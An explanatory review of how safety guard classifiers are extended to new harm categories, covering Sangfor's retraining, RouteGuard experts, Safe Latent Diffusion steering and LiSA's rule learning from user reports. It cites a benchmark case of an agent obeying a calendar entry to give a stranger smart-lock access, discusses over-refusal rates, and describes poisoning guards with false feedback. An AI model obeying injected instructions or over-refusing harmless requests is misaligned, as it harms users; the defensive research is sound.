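Learning new categories can also interfere with old ones. If a developer trains an existing guard only on examples of a new category, its performance on the old ones may drop. The simplest protection is to keep the old examples in the training data.

For each new threat, Ming and colleagues retrained Sangfor's commercial guard from the base model on all the examples they had kept from earlier rounds. They released the new version only if F1 had fallen by no more than five points on every earlier threat. After six rounds, the scores on gambling and the two misinformation categories were all within half a point of where they had started.

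Some interference still occurred. When Sangfor added role-play attacks, the first version of the new guard scored 1.5 to 2 points lower on all four earlier threats, though differences between training runs could also account for drops this small. A further stage of reinforcement learning on the accumulated data recovered most or all of each loss.

The guard also learned new categories without needing them to be a large share of the data. Sangfor's original guard had about 200,000 training examples, and the gambling round added fewer than 3,000. If the later training sets included all the original examples, as seems likely, gambling made up little more than 1% of the data, yet the guard learned to recognise it. In the two-parameter example, a share that small would have made the guard worse. Gambling examples probably conflicted much less with the others, perhaps because harm categories share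 some internal signals. Many of the gambling examples were also difficult for the existing guard, and difficult examples tend to have larger gradients.

### GuardZoo's uneven categories

Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, argue that a single guard cannot easily learn the different boundaries that different harms need. To test this, they built GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 conversations from nine existing datasets, including *BeaverTails* and OpenAI's moderation set. About half are unsafe, and a guard has to assign each of those to one of 15 categories.

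Mo and colleagues had three language models relabel every conversation. The models agreed completely on 20,133, and people decided the other 12,327. About 62% of the labels therefore come from agreement between models, which could share the same mistakes, although the paper calls the benchmark human-annotated.

The categories are very uneven. Among unsafe conversations with a single label, 2,259 are hate speech or harassment, 154 are terrorism or organised crime, 132 are mental health crises and 70 are child abuse. Of all unsafe conversations, 35% have more than one label. In one, an AI agent opens a calendar entry and follows its instruction to give a stranger permanent access to a smart lock. This conversation is labelled as an agent-safety violation, a cyberattack and unethical behaviour.

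### RouteGuard's experts and router

RouteGuard divides the work between five small guards, called experts, and a router that decides which of them should check a conversation. The experts cover these domains:

- agent safety
- cybersecurity, which includes copyright and sensitive information
- physical harm, which includes self-harm, mental health crises, and animal and child abuse
- non-violent misconduct
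- social risks, such as hate speech, misinformation and sexual content

Each expert is a fine-tuned version of the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, an open guard model. It learns to name the violations in its own domain and to answer "none" for everything else, including harm that another expert covers. Its training data therefore includes other domains as counterexamples, but it doesn't have to learn their categories.

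The router is a larger or equally small version of Qwen3Guard that writes out a set of domains. For the smart-lock conversation, the correct set has three. For a harmless conversation, the set is empty and no expert runs. If R(x) is the set of experts that the router chooses for conversation x, and Eᵢ(x) is the set of violations that expert i finds, the final answer combines them all:

V(x) = ∪ Eᵢ(x), for every i in R(x)

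The system therefore catches a violation only if the router picks the right domain and the expert then detects the violation. If the router finds the right domain 90% of the time and the expert catches 90% of what it receives, the system catches about 81%. The router is also a single model trained on every domain, so it can suffer from the interference that the experts are meant to avoid. If it classifies a conversation with an unfamiliar kind of harm as harmless, the system won't send it to any expert.

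RouteGuard does little about unevenness inside a domain. Its physical harm expert has to learn child abuse, which has at most 70 single-label examples, alongside weapons, drugs and other physical harm, which have up to 1,758. The published list of domains also omits terrorism and organised crime. That may be a mistake in the paper, but it shows how a small category could end up without an expert.

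### Whether separate experts do better

Mo and colleagues compared RouteGuard with single guards they fine-tuned on the same data. The table shows macro F1 over the 15 categories and total parameter count for the Qwen3Guard versions.

| System | Total parameters | Macro F1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single guard, 0.6B | 0.6 billion | 62.65 |
| RouteGuard, 0.6B router | 3.6 billion | 67.76 |
| Single guard, 4B | 4 billion | 69.93 |
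| RouteGuard, 4B router | 7 billion | 70.24 |
| Single guard, 8B | 8 billion | 70.54 |
| RouteGuard, 8B router | 11 billion | 70.99 |

The best RouteGuard beat the best single guard by only 0.45 points of macro F1, and scores rise steadily with total size. The gain could reflect extra parameters as much as the division into experts, although RouteGuard doesn't run every expert on every conversation. Macro F1 averages 15 categories, so a seven-point change in one of them would account for the whole difference. In a category as small as child abuse, a handful of test conversations could cause a change that large. The score also covers only unsafe conversations, so it doesn't count false alarms on harmless ones.

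The results for each domain show where separation helped.

| Domain | Expert, 0.6B | Single guard, 0.6B | Single guard, 8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent safety | 94.37 | 80.64 | 83.12 |
| Cybersecurity | 83.68 | 80.62 | 81.37 |
| Physical harm | 78.63 | 73.12 | 78.34 |
| Non-violent misconduct | 81.53 | 82.58 | 82.80 |
| Social risks | 70.66 | 68.94 | 74.23 |

The agent-safety expert did far better than a single guard more than ten times its size. Agent safety differs from the other domains in format as well as subject, since many of its examples are records of actions rather than ordinary chats. A model that has to handle both formats may do worse at each, so this result is the study's best evidence that interference hurt the single guards' performance.

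On social risks, by contrast, the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter single guards beat the small expert, and the 8-billion-parameter guard also beat an expert of its own size, which scored 71.82. Examples from other domains may help a guard detect hate speech, misinformation and sexual content, but a specialised expert trains on those examples only as counterexamples. The small agent expert's 11-point lead over the largest single guard covers one category, while the social expert trails that guard by 3.6 points across four, which helps to explain why the overall average barely moved.

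Some of RouteGuard's benefit may also come from having several models. Mo and colleagues trained five experts on all the categories, differing only in their random starting conditions, and had a router choose two for each conversation. This did slightly better than RouteGuard on macro F1 with a 0.6-billion-parameter router, but RouteGuard's specialised experts did better with a 4-billion-parameter router.

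RouteGuard had a clearer advantage on two datasets left out of training, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set. The version with a 4-billion-parameter router had a macro F1 of 31.0, compared with 28.9 for the best single guard tested and 19.2 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. RouteGuard was smaller than both, so total size cannot explain its advantage. But all the scores were less than half of those on sources used in training, and the test involved new sources rather than new harm categories.

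### Adding an expert for a new threat

In principle, a developer can add a category to RouteGuard by training one more expert, freezing the old ones and updating the router. A frozen expert always gives the same answer to the same conversation, so it can't forget. The system's answer can still change, because the updated router may stop sending some conversations to that expert. A new expert can only add labels to the combined answer, so its false alarms add to those of the existing experts.

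Mo and colleagues simulated this by introducing the five domains one at a time. For each one, they trained a new expert and updated the router on 20% of the data from all the domains so far. For comparison, they fine-tuned single guards on each domain in turn. The single guards got worse at identifying categories, while RouteGuard kept most of its performance.

The comparison gave RouteGuard an advantage, because its router trained again on old examples and the single guards did not. Sangfor's results suggest that a single guard can also keep recognising its old categories if the developer retains their data. Retraining Sangfor's 1.7-billion-parameter guard on all the data took about six hours on eight GPUs, so avoiding full retraining saves relatively little computation for small guards. Avoiding it would matter more for a large chat model, or for a developer who had to delete the old data.

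The experiment also didn't test learning from few examples, because each new expert trained on the full training set for its domain. GuardZoo has 629 conversations labelled only as agent safety, so a 20% sample of the training portion would give the router about 100 of them. For a category with five examples, a 20% sample would contain one. Mo and colleagues describe the experiment as a practical setting that assumes some access to old data, and leave learning with less old data to future work.

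A separate expert could even worsen performance on a rare category. It would keep fraud and hate speech from outweighing the category's five examples, but it could also lose what the guard might have learned from related categories. An expert that treats every other category as "none" would learn to reject the kind of related examples that DAPT depended on.

### Conflicting safety directions in an image generator

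*When Safety Collides* (Xiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows harm categories interfering with one another even without any training. The paper examines Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), a method for steering the image model Stable Diffusion away from harmful content. Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At each step, SLD estimates the direction in which a set of harmful keywords would move the image, and steers away from it. Developers usually put the keywords for every harm category into one set.

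The table shows the share of images that were harmful, for prompts about sex and prompts about violence.

| Keywords that SLD steers away from | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| The matching category only | 3.2% | 6.2% |
| Hate only | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| All categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

Steering away from all the categories was far less effective on sexual prompts than steering away from sexual content alone. Xiang and colleagues found that the directions for different categories partly cancelled out, much as c and r do in the two-parameter example. But on violent prompts, combining the keywords for hate and sexual content worked better than using either set alone.

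To solve this, the method steers away from one harm category at a time. At each step, it picks the category whose direction is closest to that of the user's prompt. Across four test sets, this lowered the share of harmful images from 7.1–25.2% to 3.9–10.2%, with almost no loss of image quality.

Choosing the category only once, at the start, was less reliable. When GPT-4o sorted each prompt into a category and SLD used the matching keywords throughout, the share of harmful images fell on two test sets but rose from 15.7% to 20.1% on a third. Xiang and colleagues attribute this partly to prompts that mix several harms. Such prompts are also common in GuardZoo, but RouteGuard's router can choose several experts for one conversation.

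This is only indirect evidence about refusals, since SLD changes an image as it forms and does not decide whether to answer. Choosing the closest category also works only if the developer has listed the right one. For a new kind of harm, the method would pick the existing category that looked most similar. Steering away from the wrong category can be worse than not steering at all, as it was when hate keywords were used on sexual prompts.

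## LiSA: learning from occasional reports after deployment

Developers using gpt-oss-safeguard must write a policy in advance, so they have to guess which exceptions it will need. LiSA (Lifelong Safety Adaptation), which Google researchers published in May 2026, instead writes rules after deployment, using reports of the guard's mistakes. It checks the actions of AI agents that read private files or send messages for people. Whether such an action is acceptable often depends on the norms of a particular workplace or family, which no general policy covers.

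The guard is an ordinary language model prompted to assess whether an action is appropriate. LiSA never changes the parameters of the guard or of the agent the guard checks.

### From a report to a rule

Each report contains a case, the guard's decision and the label the user thinks is correct. At the end of each day, a stronger language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads the new reports and writes up to three broad rules for what the guard should allow or refuse. One rule let people in confidential jobs share general or public information, such as event schedules, as long as they disclosed no protected data. LiSA merges rules with similar meanings.

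A broad rule works badly where similar cases need different decisions. If 10% of requests fall under a rule that allows them all, and 30% of those should be refused, the rule gets 3% of all requests wrong. That is also the most that narrower rules could gain there:

possible gain ≤ share of requests in the region × min(η, 1 − η)

Here η is the share of the region's requests that the guard should refuse. LiSA therefore groups similar reported cases and looks for groups that contain both labels. In one group, someone had shared news about an event that a man named Ben attended. Sharing it was mostly acceptable when the event was a public lecture, and mostly unacceptable when the news concerned a fringe group with radical beliefs. For each mixed group, LiSA writes one local rule for allowing and one for refusing, which list the details that separate the cases.

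When a new request arrives, LiSA retrieves up to two local and two broad rules about similar cases. It drops any broad rule with too little evidence and puts the rest in the guard's prompt, along with similar past cases. The guard considers whether each rule applies, then decides. If no rules are left, the base guard decides without rules or past cases.

### How much evidence a broad rule needs

If s reports support a broad rule and c contradict it, its confidence score is the lower δ-quantile of a beta distribution:

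confidence = Q_δ[Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)]

The distribution shows how plausible each value of the rule's true accuracy is, given the reports and an initial assumption that all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely. LiSA sets δ to 0.05, so if the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% chance that the rule's true accuracy is above its confidence score. With no contradicting reports, the formula simplifies to δ^(1/(s + 1)).

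| Supporting reports | Contradicting reports | Raw accuracy | Confidence |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0 | 100% | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 30 | 0 | 100% | 0.91 |
| 5 | 1 | 83% | 0.48 |
| 7 | 1 | 88% | 0.57 |

Raw accuracy, s ÷ (s + c) for s supporting and c contradicting reports, is 1 whether a rule has one, ten or thirty uncontradicted reports. It also ranks a rule with a single supporting report above a rule with seven supporting reports and one against. LiSA's default threshold is 0.55, so a broad rule needs five supporting reports if none contradict it and seven if one does. This check doesn't apply to local rules, and two similar reports with opposite labels are enough to create a pair of them.

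The counts are weaker evidence than the formula assumes, because LiSA initially counts all of a day's reports for or against every rule written that day, whatever their subject. Suppose a day's ten reports all concern actions the guard should have refused, but only one involves nuclear material. A new rule against helping with nuclear material would start with ten supporting reports and a confidence of 0.76. If the other nine reports concerned harmless actions the guard had blocked, the same rule would start with nine contradicting reports and stay out of use.

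LiSA may also count some evidence more than once, because it adds up the counts when it merges rules. The rule about public information had 170 supporting reports and two contradicting ones, even though each privacy simulation had only 500 requests and the guard presumably got most of them right.

Another bias comes from collecting reports only on mistakes. Suppose a guard blocks 100 requests about nuclear reactions, 95 of them correctly, and the five students it wrongly blocked all complain. Because the 95 correct refusals generate no reports, a rule allowing questions about nuclear reactions would have five reports for it, none against and a confidence of 0.61, yet it would be right for only five of the 100 requests. One report of a wrongly allowed request would lower the confidence to 0.48 and take the rule out of use, but only after the guard had let that request through. The confidence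 score wouldn't reveal the problem, though Gemini might avoid it by writing a narrower rule.

### Results of the simulated deployment

The LiSA team simulated deployment on three datasets. PrivacyLens+ and ConFaide+ cover whether sharing information is appropriate in a given context, and AgentHarm covers harmful tasks for agents. The guard received 50 requests a day for ten days on each privacy dataset, and 60 a day for five days on AgentHarm. After each day, LiSA received the correct label for every request the guard had got wrong. The team then tested the guard on separate requests, 500 for each privacy dataset and 116 for AgentHarm.

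The table shows macro F1 on the last day, averaged over the three datasets, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the guard. In the last two columns, the team flipped each reported label with 10% or 20% probability.

| Method | What it stores | Correct labels | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Base guard | Nothing | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| AGrail | Safety checklists | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 |
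| Synapse | Individual past cases | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| ReasoningBank | Broad rules | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | Broad and local rules | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

Broad rules were the most useful thing to store when the labels were correct, and ReasoningBank came fairly close to LiSA. With 20% of labels flipped, ReasoningBank fell slightly below Synapse. A wrong label in Synapse affects only requests similar to that case, whereas ReasoningBank can turn it into a rule that affects many decisions. (The team had to simplify both methods, which other researchers had designed for longer agent tasks.)

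LiSA's two additions, local rules and a confidence check, help in different circumstances. With correct labels, removing the local rules lowered the score from 0.962 to 0.931. Removing the confidence check lowered it only to 0.959, but made results vary about twice as much between runs. With 20% of labels flipped, LiSA scored 0.854 without the confidence check, no better than ReasoningBank. A check based on raw accuracy raised this to 0.883, and the beta formula raised it to 0.917. About half of the confidence check's benefit therefore came from accounting for the amount of evidence.

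LiSA's score also depends on which model writes the rules. With correct labels, it fell to 0.915 when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote them instead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. A report supplies one case and its label, so the model has to infer which other cases the rule should cover. Rapid Response similarly relied on a model to turn one attack into many variants.

LiSA can give a guard information it lacked, such as a family's views on what is private. But the experiments did not hold out a harm category, so they don't show whether a few reports could teach the guard a new one. Two of the three datasets concern privacy, and averages over AgentHarm would hide a failure on a rare category. The LiSA paper calls the reports sparse because they cover only mistakes, but the simulation produced a report for every mistake, and real users would probably report far fewer.

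### A harder test and a more exact way to count

LiSA's advantage over AGrail was much smaller when *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) tested both on a mixed stream from three other sets of agent safety and security cases. LiSA scored 0.80 and AGrail 0.78. With 10% of labels flipped, LiSA scored 0.76 and AGrail 0.77. In the LiSA team's own test at that noise level, LiSA led by almost nine points. The *VEPA* scores are cumulative and include early mistakes, so they are not directly comparable with the final-day scores above. Still, they suggest that LiSA's resistance to wrong labels depends on the kind of case.

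VEPA, proposed by Nguyen and colleagues, scored 0.86 on the mixed stream and 0.81 with flipped labels. A language model first converts each action into a fixed set of fields, such as the recipient and the sensitivity of the data. Rules are conditions on these fields. For example, a rule might refuse any action that sends confidential data outside the organisation. Software can then run a new rule on every past case with a known label and count exactly how many of the cases it covers support or contradict it. This avoids LiSA's practice of counting unrelated reports from the same day.

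VEPA also rejects any new rule that would conflict with an existing one. Removing its checks on new rules lowered F1 by 0.13, compared with 0.03 for removing the evidence requirement, so preventing contradictions mattered more than waiting for evidence in this test. However, VEPA can only write rules about details its fields record. If a new harm depends on some other detail, the developer has to add a field for it before VEPA can learn from reports of that harm.

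### False reports from attackers

LiSA acknowledges that real reports may be systematically wrong, but tests only random errors. If each label has a 20% chance of being wrong, five reports on one subject will all be wrong about once in 3,000 cases. An attacker, though, can submit five false reports, and all five could come from one user because LiSA's formula counts reports rather than users. Local rules have no evidence threshold, and a single false report that resembles a genuine one could create a pair.

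Spammers already attack filters this way. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes at least four large attempts to mislead Gmail's spam filter between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammers reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Bursztein recommends limiting how much any one user can contribute and testing each new version on a trusted set of examples before release. A developer could add both protections to LiSA.

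In *MEMBRANE*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested deliberate attacks on a similar guard, which stores descriptions of attacks alongside harmless requests that resemble them. They added false entries at a rate of 20%. When the attacker could influence only the feedback, entries meant to make the guard allow harmful requests raised the share it missed from 2.1% to 2.5%. Entries meant to cause over-refusal raised the share of harmless requests it refused from 10.8% to 15.4%.

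An attacker who could write directly to the guard's memory raised over-refusal to 32.1%. Giving unchecked entries a tenth of the normal weight brought it back to 10.8%. The same weighting would fit LiSA's formula, which also works with fractions of a report. But if an unchecked report counted as a tenth, a rule would need 41 of them instead of five, so genuine users would also wait longer for their reports to take effect.

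Sangfor's guard learns new categories through retraining, and a person confirms each new threat. Ming and colleagues keep this step partly to make the system harder to poison with false evidence. Confirming a threat and preparing the examples takes staff about two hours, and the whole update takes 16 to 24 hours. This would be little time for a serious harm category, but each of LiSA's many local exceptions could need a separate decision.

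### The cost of waiting for mistakes

If LiSA needs five supporting reports before it uses a rule, and people report one in ten of the harmful requests that the guard misses, the guard will miss about 50 on average before the rule takes effect. The reporting rate for misuse could be much lower, because someone who gets help with a weapon has no reason to complain. People whose harmless requests are blocked do have a reason, so real reports could produce many rules for allowing requests and few for refusing them.

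Sangfor partly avoids this problem by also searching its traffic for conversations unlike the guard's training data. It groups similar conversations and sends a group to staff once it contains 30. This can reveal a new category without any complaints, but 30 conversations is a lot for a rare category.

In *Low stakes alignment*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano sets out when learning from mistakes is good enough. Over T decisions, the system should lose no more than roughly this much value compared with one that behaves as intended throughout:

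ρ × k × √T

ρ is the most that one decision can matter, and k is the delay, in decisions, before the system can learn from new data. The loss per decision shrinks as T grows, since √T ÷ T gets smaller. Christiano argues that a similar bound should hold for neural networks, though the proof covers only simpler models. The bound is useful only if ρk, the damage the system can do before it retrains, is small compared with everything at stake. ρ is small for a rude message, but if one answer could help someone kill thousands of people, ρ is so large that good average behaviour afterwards would not make up for it.

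Lowering LiSA's threshold shortens the delay but doesn't remove it. At a threshold of 0.2, one uncontradicted report would be enough to create a rule, even if it were false. LiSA lets developers set separate thresholds for rules that refuse and rules that allow, although its team did not show how well this controls the two kinds of error. At a threshold of 0.95, a rule that allows would require 58 uncontradicted reports.

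For nuclear weapons, a developer would still need a written policy or generated examples before the first dangerous request arrives. Reports could then help correct over-refusal, such as when the guard blocks a radiographer's question about disposing of old equipment. The radiographer has a reason to report the mistake, and a specialist could check the proposed exception before the guard uses it.
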